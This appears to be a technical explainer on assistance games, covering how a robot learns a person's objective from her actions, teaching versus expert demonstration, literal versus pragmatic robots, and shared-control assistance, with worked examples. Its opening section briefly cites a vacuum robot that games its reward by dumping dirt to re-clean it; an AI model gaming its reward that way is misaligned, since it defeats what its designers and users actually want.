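# What a robot learns from human actions in assistance games, and what it loses by acting for the human

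## The assistance game: a robot that must learn its objective from a person

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a robot who work toward the same goal. Both earn the same reward, so the robot has no interests of its own. At the start, only the person knows what earns the reward, and the robot has to learn this from what the person does. "Robot" here means any artificial agent, including software.

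Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which also gave it its first name, usually shortened to CIRL. More recent papers mostly call it an assistance game. Their motive was that people are bad at stating objectives. In a textbook example they borrow, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt back out and clean it up again. They proposed a robot that stays unsure of the objective and learns about it as it goes, instead of looking for a better-worded objective.

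Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a person and a robot make a meal together. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At every step, each prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. If they make the meal she wants, both get a reward of 1; otherwise both get 0. The robot does not know which meal she wants, and she is not allowed to tell it, a restriction that represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. The robot therefore has to infer the meal from her actions. If she starts with the tomatoes, soup looks likely. If she starts with the meat, the robot learns little, since both recipes need it.

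### The formal game

The definition has a handful of parts, and each has a counterpart in the kitchen.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| States, s | Everything about the world that both players can see | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| Human actions, h, and robot actions, r | What each player can do in one step | Prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing |
| Transitions, T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The prepared units join the pile |
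| Reward parameter, θ | What the person wants; she sees it, the robot does not | Sandwich or soup |
| Reward, R(s, h, r; θ) | One number that both players receive | 1 for the right meal, 0 otherwise |
| Prior, P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ, known to both players | Say, an even chance of either meal |
| Discount, γ | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | How much a late dinner costs |

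Play begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. The two players then act, collect the reward, see each other's actions and move to the next state, over and over. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, that makes this expected sum as large as possible:

E[ R(s₀, h₀, r₀; θ) + γ R(s₁, h₁, r₁; θ) + γ² R(s₂, h₂, r₂; θ) + … ]

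The robot "receives" the reward only in the sense that the reward is used to evaluate its policy. The policy's only inputs are states and actions, so the robot cannot observe the reward and infer θ from it.

The order of moves varies between papers. In the 2016 definition, both players choose simultaneously, so the robot can't use the person's action as evidence until the next step. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the person moves first and the robot responds within the same step.

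### Watching a person, modelling a person, playing with a person

The assistance game's older name refers to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), from which the model developed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind behaviour that is already optimal. Usually many reward functions fit the behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The robot in an assistance game also maintains such a distribution.

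In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a robot watches a person, infers her reward function and acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in this. The first is that the robot adopts her reward as its own, so a robot that infers she wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix, and in the assistance game the robot's aim from the start is to maximise her reward. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as though no robot existed, while the robot only watches. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may do better to act differently, for example by showing it where the spare coffee is instead of brewing a cup as fast as she can. Because both players share the reward, she gains from teaching and the robot gains from learning, so nobody has to add teaching or learning as a separate objective.

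*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) is a second predecessor of the assistance game, and it already included a helper. In its "hidden-goal" model, a person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, and an assistant sees everything except the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may pass. The goal stays fixed for the whole episode, so each of the person's actions is evidence about the same goal.

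Fern and colleagues' model differs from an assistance game in how it treats the person. It takes her policy as given. The policy sets the probabilities of her actions for each state and goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". This makes her part of the environment. In an assistance game she is a player, whose best action can depend on what the robot currently believes and what it will do next. The two models coincide if her policy in the game is held fixed. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), who train an assistant for the building game Minecraft in *AssistanceZero*, start by fixing a model of the human and looking for the assistant policy that does best alongside it.

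Treating her policy as fixed makes the mathematics much easier, but it leaves out her reasons for adapting. The 2014 model by Fern and colleagues is still more flexible in one respect, because it can use any human behaviour, including behaviour learned from real users, whereas the 2016 solution assumes that the person plans perfectly.

### One belief update

To learn from an action, the robot needs some account of how wants produce actions. The usual one is the noisily rational human. Write Q(s, h; θ) for the value of an action: the total reward to expect if she takes h now and play continues from there. The model then gives

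P(h | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, h; θ))

so that better actions are more likely and mistakes are possible, with expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The number β says how rational she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she settles on the best actions only.

Now strip the kitchen down. The two meals are equally likely, and she is about to prepare either bread or tomatoes, taking no account of the robot. Let the ingredient that suits her meal be worth 2 and the other one 0 (larger stakes than Malik and colleagues use), with β = 1. If she wants a sandwich, the probability that she prepares bread is

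e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

and if she wants soup it is 0.12. She prepares bread. By Bayes' rule the robot multiplies each meal's prior probability by the likelihood of bread under that meal, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

P(sandwich | bread) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.88

The posterior equals the likelihood only because the prior was even and the two meals mirror each other.

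Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and an even chance between two possibilities is one bit. A belief split 0.88 to 0.12 has about 0.53 bits, so her action has removed about 0.47 bits of the robot's uncertainty about θ. If she had chosen tomatoes, the belief would have shifted equally far the other way, and the uncertainty would have fallen by the same amount. The average reduction over her possible actions is therefore also about 0.47 bits, and this average is the mutual information between her action and θ.

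The figure depends heavily on β. When β is 0.5, the same action raises the robot's belief only to 0.73 and provides about 0.16 bits of information. When β is 2, it raises the belief to 0.98 and provides about 0.87 bits. The formula uses only the product of β and the difference in value, so the robot can't distinguish a careless person facing a stark choice from a careful person facing a mild one.

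The update also depends on what she would have done had she wanted something else. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building task, the person wants one of two shapes and does not mind where it stands. The robot learns nothing from her first block, because she would have placed the same block for either shape. As they point out, the likelihood of an action depends on her whole policy, not just on the action. If people who want soup always handled the bread first, then handling the bread would be a sign that a person wants soup.

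### Why the belief is enough to plan with

After an hour in the kitchen, the robot has a long record of who did what. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it doesn't need this record, because there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief, its probability distribution over θ. In statistical terms, the belief is a sufficient statistic. This holds because θ is the only thing hidden from the robot. If two histories leave the same ingredients on the counter and the same probability that the person wants soup, nothing that happens later can depend on which history occurred, so the robot has no reason to treat them differently.

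Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 corollary for the claim that some optimal human policy needs only the state and θ. The corollary is weaker, since it also lets the person's policy depend on the robot's belief. This dependence matters in practice because a person who can see that the robot has already learned her objective has no more reason to explain it.

The same structure makes the game easier to solve, up to a point. Finding the best joint plan for two players with separate private information generally takes an enormous amount of computation. Here the private information is a single fact that one player sees once, at the start, so the game can be reduced to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning when it cannot see part of the state.

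The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything public but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The person applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees her action, updates its belief about θ and issues the next pair of instructions. Each state in the coordinator's problem combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are only |S| × |Θ| states. Every pair of policies in the game has a matching coordinator policy with the same expected reward, so finding the coordinator's best policy also finds the best pair.

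But the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of meals. With four possible actions and two meals, there are 4² = 16 rules for the person, and pairing each with one of the robot's four actions gives 64 instructions to compare at each step. With ten meals there are over four million. Malik and colleagues removed this growth. Since the person knows θ and the planner has the robot's response to each of her actions, the planner can compute her choice directly and compare only the robot's four actions. Their method needs only the probabilities of her actions given the actions' values, so it also works for a person who is noisily rational rather than perfectly rational.

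Large games are still hard to solve. Fern and colleagues show that the hidden-goal model is as hard as the general POMDP problem in the worst case, even when the world responds deterministically. Their proof uses contrived cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late to help. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated play in which θ can change every round and the assistant sees the reward afterwards. They give efficient algorithms that approach about 63% of the reward the best fixed pair of policies would get, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

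The optimal pair is what the person and the robot could achieve if they agreed on their policies before she learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the person, so the optimal pair is best read as an upper limit on how well the two can do.

### Bits and value

Mutual information measures how much the robot learns. It does not measure whether the learning was any use. For that one needs the value of information, the expected gain in reward from being able to choose after an observation instead of before it:

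(expected reward of the best choice made after seeing h) − (expected reward of the best choice made without it)

In the simplified kitchen example, the robot could also prepare one ingredient of its own, worth 2 if it suits the meal and 0 if it does not. If the robot chooses before seeing the person's action, it is right half the time, for an expected value of 1. Seeing her action first raises its accuracy to 88% and the expected value to 1.76. Her action therefore adds 0.76 to the expected value of the robot's choice, in addition to any value the bread itself has.

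Now suppose everything is the same except that the robot starts out 95% sure that she wants a sandwich. Seeing her prepare bread makes it more confident, while seeing her prepare tomatoes lowers its confidence to 72%. A sandwich is still more likely, so the robot prepares bread in both cases, and its expected reward is 1.9 whether it watches or not. Her action still carries about 0.10 bits of information on average, but that information has no value for this decision. Conversely, with the even prior, making the stakes of the robot's choice a hundred times larger makes observing her action a hundred times more valuable, while the information stays at 0.47 bits.

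In a longer game, the sum has to include every later decision that the observation might change, so information that is useless now may be useful ten minutes later. Some kinds of help require very little information. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that their assistant can dig a house's foundation while knowing almost nothing about the house, but needs specific information to add the final decorations.

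The robot gets all this information from the person's actions, but its purpose is to let the person do less. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the person's actions as having two roles, earning reward and signalling what she wants. When an assistant earns the reward for her, it loses some of those signals, so it has to weigh acting against standing back. Laidlaw and colleagues measure success partly by how few actions the human takes. In simulation, their model of a human builder placed or broke about 200 blocks when it worked alone and 158 with the trained assistant, and more of the house got built with the assistant. The assistant never saw the about 42 actions it saved. It lost nothing by missing some of them, such as the placing of one more block in a wall whose shape was already clear. But the assistant sometimes builds a wall too high, and it finds out when the person breaks a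 block.

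## What a single human action is worth: its product, its information and its use for teaching

In a small enough game, one can value the work a human action does separately from what the robot learns from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a game, about office supplies.

### Paperclips and staples

A person wants paperclips and staples, and the robot does not know which she values more. One paperclip is worth θ to her and one staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

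The robot learns nothing after its move, and the reward is linear in θ, so its best move depends only on μ, the mean of its belief about θ. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any game in which the robot acts alone after a period of learning.) In expectation, 90 paperclips are worth 90μ and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − μ), while 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. So the robot makes 90 paperclips if μ is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

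Suppose she ignores the robot and makes the items she values most. The paper calls this demonstration by expert. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. She might make one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4, and makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each.

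Now let her take the robot's response into account. Counting the output of both players, her three options are worth

two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

One of each is best when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ from 41/92 to 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554).

When θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, so two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes the mixture, worth 50, for a total of 51. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 in the value of her own output and gains 4.1 in the value of the robot's. This is a teaching action, one she chooses partly for what the robot will learn from it.

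The robot's best response stays the same once it works out what she is doing. If she makes two paperclips, the robot now infers a mean of 0.78 instead of 0.75, and making 90 paperclips is still its best reply. If she makes one of each, it still infers a mean of 1/2. Neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

### Pricing the product and the information

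The table below shows these payoffs averaged over θ. The averages are integrals of the game's payoffs, not figures from the paper. The table also shows the mutual information between her action and θ, in bits.

| What she does | Bits | Her output | Robot's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Expert choice | 1 | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.00 |
| Optimal teaching choice | 1.39 | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
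| One of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.58 | 1.44 | 66.67 | 68.11 |

An ordinary expert choice by the human adds 19 to the total. Her two items account for 1.5 of that, and the other 17.5 comes from the robot using its turn better, so over 90% of the value of her action is the information it gives the robot.

The robot gets most of this information from the human's ordinary behaviour. A robot that knew θ exactly would earn 67.78, so the expert choice already delivers about 98% of what perfect knowledge is worth. Teaching supplies nearly all of the remaining 2% or so. The benefit is concentrated in the 11% of cases where the human values the two items almost equally, and in those cases teaching raises the total by 2.5 on average and by 5 at most.

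The last row is a policy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to illustrate the robot's reasoning. It conveys the most bits in the table but earns less than the expert choice, because it doesn't always separate the cases in which the robot should act differently. A person with θ = 0.65 makes one of each, so the robot can't tell her apart from someone who is indifferent. The robot then makes a mixture worth 50, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 58.5.

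The information in the human's expert choice is worth much more than its product partly because the robot is so productive. If the robot's output were 45 times smaller, so that it could make at most two items of one kind, as she can, the product of her choice would still be worth 1.5, but the information would be worth only about 0.39.

### Why an expert is not always the best demonstrator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the paperclips game to prove a theorem about games in which the person and the robot take turns during a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone. If the person demonstrates as an expert, the robot's best response is to use ordinary IRL and then act on the mean of its belief. The theorem is that in some of these games, expert demonstration is not her best response to that robot. The expert choice and the teaching choice can still be the same, as they are in the paperclips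 game at θ = 0.9. But a designer who builds a robot to learn from experts should expect experienced users to stop behaving like experts, because they get better results that way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid to see how much this matters in a larger problem. The person steers the robot for the first half of the game, then the robot restarts from a random square and steers itself. Both players know where the grid's several centres of reward are, and θ sets how good or bad each one is. An expert drives straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. A person who teaches also visits the other good area.

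Calculating her best route exactly is expensive, so they used an approximation that picks the route τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) is how much of each reward feature the route collects, and φ(θ) is the average amount the robot would expect from someone with that θ. The first term is the reward along the route. The second, weighted by η, penalises routes that would mislead the robot about θ.

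The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn values of θ, with 3 reward features and with 10. The main measure was regret, here the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true θ. Teaching routes led to significantly lower regret than expert routes, and the robot's inferred rewards were also closer to the true ones. The advantage in closeness was larger with 3 features, which the researchers take as a sign that teaching is easier with fewer features.

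A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from the teacher's route. If it assumes perfect behaviour instead, the teacher cannot show it which θ is correct among the many that share the same best route. A real user knows much less than the teacher in all these runs, which was an algorithm with full knowledge of how the robot learns.

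### People who know that someone is learning from them

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence about real people. Participants moved around grids on a screen. Some earned a bonus for doing the task, while others earned one based on how well a partner would do after watching them.

The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals. For two of them, one approach indicated the destination more clearly than the other. People who were showing took the clearer approach in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. They did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it.

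The second experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. People doing the task walked efficiently to the goal, while people demonstrating it took detours across several safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth over them. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the rewards better from the demonstrations than from the efficient routes.

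So people do teach when asked. But they lost no points by taking detours over safe tiles, so the tile experiment can't measure how much reward they would give up to teach. They also had a human learner in mind, not a robot.

### Literal and pragmatic robots

The IRL algorithm in that experiment is a literal robot, meaning that it interprets human actions as if the person were alone. A pragmatic robot assumes the person chose those actions partly to inform it. The two robots differ in the likelihood they use in Bayes' rule.

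The planning method of Malik and colleagues produces pragmatic readings as a by-product, because it values each of her actions by the response it will get from the robot:

Q(s, h; θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, h, r) × V(s′, the robot's plan after seeing h; θ)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and V is the reward still to come. The robot's belief update uses these values in place of those for a person working alone. An action that does no work at all can have a high value if it leads to the right response.

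In the kitchen example, the robot begins with the meat, which both the sandwich and the soup need. A person who ignores the robot might then prepare any ingredient if she wants soup, and meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. If she picks at random among these, seeing her prepare bread raises the probability of a sandwich only from 50% to 60%. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. The robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it can infer from her doing nothing that she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing prepares no food but gives the robot a full bit of information, although it would be a poor way to cook alone.

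*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had earlier solved a similar cooking game for a noisily rational person. With four recipes and β = 5, a person who teaches and a pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a person who ignores the robot and a literal robot. When the person was very erratic (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. The two pairs differ in both the person and the robot, so we can't tell whether the gain comes from her teaching or from how the robot interprets her actions.

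Malik and colleagues separated the two by pairing simulated people with robots built for someone else. The table shows the share of meals made correctly when there were four recipes and three ingredients.

| Person | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
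| Teaches, makes mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Ignores the robot, makes no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Ignores the robot, makes mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Whether the human teaches matters much more here than how the robot interprets her actions. When she teaches, a literal robot that expects no mistakes does as well as a pragmatic one. In the paperclips game, literal and pragmatic robots also make exactly the same items, although their beliefs differ slightly after each of her actions.

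### The inference ceiling

In other games, a literal robot can't be taught at all. Lazarski and Fisac explain why. Suppose there are two possible goals. Working alone, a person with the true goal has k equally good actions, and a person with the other goal has m. She takes an action that is on both lists. If people always choose at random among their best actions, the likelihoods are 1/k and 1/m, and Bayes' rule gives the true goal a probability of

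m·b / (m·b + k·b′)

where b and b′ are the prior probabilities of the true goal and the other goal. This is the inference ceiling. It is below 1, and assuming a more rational person can't raise it, since the formula already assumes perfect rationality. If k equals m, the robot learns nothing.

Their block-building task shows how bad this can get. The human has placed one block and the robot has put a second on top of it, which suits both possible shapes. Each player has one block left. One shape, the low one, needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

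Suppose she wants the low shape. Her only good move is to place her block at the side, so k = 1. A person who wants the L could start with either block, so m = 2. When she places her block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the low shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, this is still less than one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the L. A prior of 20%, for example, rises only to 33%. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and completes it with a block at the side, so when b is below 1/3 she gets the wrong shape whichever move she makes.

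A pragmatic robot can exceed the ceiling by reasoning about how a person would teach a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. In this example, the prior is still 20%, the literal robot's own β is 1, and it gains one point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. If the person wants the L and starts on top, the literal robot finishes it with probability 0.88. If she starts at the side, the probability falls to 0.66. Both first moves are equally good for building an L when the robot's response is ignored, but a teaching person considers that response and starts on top. The pragmatic robot therefore infers that a block at the side must mean the low shape.

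For this class of games, Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning yields an optimal pair of policies and that a single human action removes all of the robot's uncertainty. The result needs strong assumptions:

- Every goal must have its own teaching actions, which no other goal shares.
- Teaching must cost nothing, so the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
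- The person must be close to perfectly rational.

The paperclips game fails the first two conditions. It has infinitely many values of θ but only three human actions, and the human loses up to 0.11 by making one of each. Lazarski and Fisac leave it to later work to treat games in which one action is best for several goals.

The third condition is hard to meet when the imagined literal robot hardly ever makes mistakes, because the advantage of starting the L on top almost disappears and only an extremely careful person would act on it. When b is below 1/3, the person's β has to grow exponentially with the literal robot's β.

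The paper's experimental evidence is a set of calculated belief curves for the block task, with no human participants. As her β rises, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty. With a 20% prior, the pragmatic robot's calculated belief in the low shape is 31% when her β is 1 and 95% when it is 10. At β = 1, the pragmatic robot would also build the wrong shape.

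Both players must also settle on the same code. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue is the natural code, but pressing blue for red works equally well if both expect it. Lazarski and Fisac resolve such ties by starting from how a person would act alone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let the two learn a code over many rounds, with the person rarely changing her policy so that the assistant can keep up. If the two share a mapping from sequences of her actions to assistant policies before they start, the upper bound on their shortfall from the 63% benchmark grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Without that agreement, the bound grows faster, with the number of rounds to the power 3/4.

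### What if she isn't teaching?

A pragmatic robot takes a risk, because it reads a lesson into behaviour that may not contain one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that a literal robot is the safer choice. They prove a ranking that holds in every game where both players receive the same payoff:

teaching person, pragmatic robot ≥ teaching person, literal robot ≥ non-teaching person, literal robot ≥ non-teaching person, pragmatic robot

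The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching person. The second holds because a teaching person does at least as well with a literal robot as she would by ignoring it. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a person who ignores it. So a robot that wrongly assumes the person is not teaching does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes she is.

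Suppose that in the block task 20% of people want the low shape, the rest want the L, and the robot's prior reflects this. With perfectly rational players, a pragmatic robot and a teaching person always build the right shape. A literal robot always builds the L, so it is right 80% of the time whether or not people teach. A pragmatic robot with people who don't teach is right only 60% of the time, because half of those who want an L start at the side and the robot then builds the low shape. The pragmatic robot is right more often than the literal one only if more than half of people teach. If just 1% of people wanted the low shape, about 98% would have to teach.

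Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues collected. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were only doing the task. More surprisingly, it was also slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one.

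Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group did not teach as the model expects. The teaching model was the better description for only 70.0% of them, while the non-teaching model was the better description for 89.7% of the other group. But simulating that mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy only to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also deviate from the model in other, unidentified ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help either. They prove that such a model can be worse at inferring objectives, because every detail of the behaviour counts towards predictive accuracy, but inference depends only on how the behaviour differs between objectives.

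These results are strong evidence against assuming that people teach as the theory prescribes. The evidence is weaker for games that limit how many actions a person can take. On the tile grid, a person can keep walking over safe tiles until even a literal robot understands, but the block builder has only one move.

In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot, even one with an inaccurate model of the person, responds more to what she does and so gives her more control over the outcome. This is true in the block task, where neither of her moves gets her the low shape with the literal robot, but one of them does with the pragmatic robot. Whether the extra control outweighs its drawbacks depends on how much one trusts the robot's prior. Suppose the robot's prior for the low shape is 20% but half of all people want it. The literal robot is then right only 50%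 of the time, while the pragmatic robot is right 75% of the time even if nobody teaches. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a literal robot with a wrong prior is no longer the best response to anyone. Milli and Dragan have the better case when the robot's prior is reliable and its users are untrained. But when a robot is confidently wrong about what people want, a single action needs to be able to change what the robot does, so Lazarski and Fisac's reply succeeds in that case. They have not tested it with people.

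The only direct test with people in this group of studies is a small pilot by Malik and colleagues. Twelve participants, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. The experimenters told them which robot was designed to expect teaching. With two to four recipes, the robots did about equally well. With five, the pragmatic robot did significantly better, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it overall. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. These results are encouraging for pragmatic robots, but the participants knew that a robot was learning from them and had an obvious way to help it.

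Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach and people better at teaching them. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried training people by giving novices guidance on how to demonstrate a motor skill, using only eight demonstrations. Robot learning improved by 89% on the skill the novices had practised and by 70% on skills they had not seen in training.

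## How the robot's own actions remove, distort or sharpen the evidence

The robot can only learn from choices the person gets to make. Once it does part of the work, some of her choices never happen, and she makes others in a situation that the robot has created. What it can still learn depends on the likelihood, which is a product with one factor for each of her choices:

P(h | s, what the robot does, θ)

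The robot chooses its actions from its belief, without access to θ, so they are equally probable whichever θ is true and cancel out of Bayes' rule. They still affect what the robot learns, because they determine which choices the human faces and how much depends on each one.

### Four divisions of labour

This version of the simplified kitchen keeps the even prior, stakes and β, but the meal now involves four choices of ingredient. The table compares four ways of dividing the work, and its last column shows the average information the robot gains about the meal, out of a possible one bit.

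| Division of labour | What the robot sees | What enters the likelihood | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives orders, and the robot may override them | All four orders | Each order, given how she expects the robot to treat it | 0.89 bits if she expects it to obey |
| They alternate | Two of the four choices | Only the choices on her turns | 0.69 bits |
| The robot acts first | None of the four choices | Nothing, unless she reacts | 0 bits |
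| They share control of one motion | All her inputs | Each input, given the help she is getting | Depends on how she reacts to the help |

When she gives orders, the robot sees each one before it decides what to do, so it could override all four and still have all the evidence. But the figure assumes that she chooses her orders as though the robot will follow them. Suppose she expects the robot to ignore half of them, regardless of what she orders. Ordering the right ingredient then gains her only 1 on average instead of 2. This has the same effect as halving β, and each order provides 0.16 bits instead of 0.47. If she expects the robot to ignore every order, she has no reason to choose carefully, and her orders carry no information. A habit of overriding orders therefore weakens the evidence in later ones, because she comes to expect it.

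When the human and the robot alternate, the robot sees half the choices but gets more than three quarters of the information, because her later choices partly repeat what the earlier ones revealed. What it learns also depends on which choices it leaves to her. In the original kitchen, both recipes need meat, so if the robot uses its turns on the meat, it leaves her the choices that distinguish a sandwich from soup. If it uses them on bread and tomatoes, it may leave her with only the meat, which wouldn't show which recipe she wants.

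When the robot acts first, the human never makes her choice, so the robot's belief about what she wants doesn't change. This is true even if the robot guesses correctly and prepares the bread she would have ordered. It can still learn from her reaction, such as throwing the bread away, by including that reaction in the likelihood. It can also include her silence if it knows that she noticed the bread and could have objected.

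Shared control is harder to classify. For example, a person might push a joystick while the robot adds its own motion to hers. The robot sees every input, but she pushes differently when the robot is already helping her.

### Shared control and the robot that believes itself

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) studies people steering a robot arm towards one of several objects. The arm moves by the sum of the person's input u and the robot's assistance a. The robot knows where the objects are but has to infer which one the person wants, using the noisily rational model with costs in place of values.

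Many earlier systems predicted the goal from only two positions, where the arm started and where it is now. If the arm has taken an efficient route to the cup so far, the cup is probably the goal. This is reasonable when the user does all the steering, because the route then reflects the user's inputs. With assistance, the robot infers that the user wants the cup, moves the arm towards it, and then treats the arm's new position as further evidence for the cup. Javdani and colleagues call this positive feedback. To avoid it, they calculate the likelihood from the user's inputs alone, as the product of P(u | x, g) over time, where u is the user's input, x is the arm's position and g is a possible goal.

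This formula leaves out a because the paper assumes that the user acts as if there were no assistance. The paper acknowledges that models of users who adapt are more general but require too much computation for continuous motion. The assumption can cause a different error.

Suppose a robot is already moving its arm towards a cup. It gives an 80% chance that the person wants the cup and a 20% chance that she doesn't mind where the arm goes. At each step she either pushes the joystick towards the cup or leaves it alone. Without the robot's help, pushing would be worth 2 to her if she wants the cup and 0 if she doesn't mind. With β = 1, she would then leave the joystick alone with probability 0.12 if she wants the cup and 0.5 if she doesn't mind.

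She wants the cup, sees that the arm is on its way and leaves the joystick alone. A robot that ignores its own help now calculates

P(wants the cup | no input) = (0.8 × 0.12) / (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

The robot has mistaken her satisfaction with its help for indifference. If it helps only when it is at least half sure that she wants the cup, it now stops. She has to push again, which raises its belief to 0.63, so it resumes. She lets go, and the belief falls to 0.29. Each cycle of letting go and pushing multiplies the odds the robot assigns to her wanting the cup by 0.42, so it gradually becomes convinced that she wants nothing, even though she is using its help sensibly.

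If the robot includes its own help in the likelihood, its belief that the person wants the cup stays at 80%. The arm is already moving towards the cup, so pushing adds nothing, and a person who wants the cup is as likely to leave the joystick alone as one who is indifferent. If the other possibility is instead a person who wants a bowl on the other side of the table, she has a reason to push against the robot and would leave the joystick alone with a probability of only 0.12. No input is then evidence for the cup, and the belief rises to 94%.

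Javdani and colleagues' system avoids the first error, even though it ignores the robot's help. Its possible goals are all objects, and none represents indifference. While the arm is far from all the objects, giving no input has the same cost under every goal, so the probabilities don't change. As a result, the system also misses the confirmation in the bowl example.

When the arm is close to an object, the system does treat a lack of input as evidence. The model penalizes staying near the cup less if the person wants the cup, so the probability that she wants it rises. This makes sense if she brought the arm there, but the formula does not distinguish that from the robot bringing it there. Some of the positive feedback therefore returns, because the robot can make an object seem more likely to be the goal by moving the arm close to it.

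Some participants said they had to compensate for the robot's motion. The system treats a push against that motion as a push towards some object, when the person may only want the robot to slow down.

### Helping without asking

Javdani and colleagues' robot never acts in order to learn. It picks the assistance with the lowest average cost, weighting each goal by its probability:

Σ P(g) × Q(x, u, a; g)

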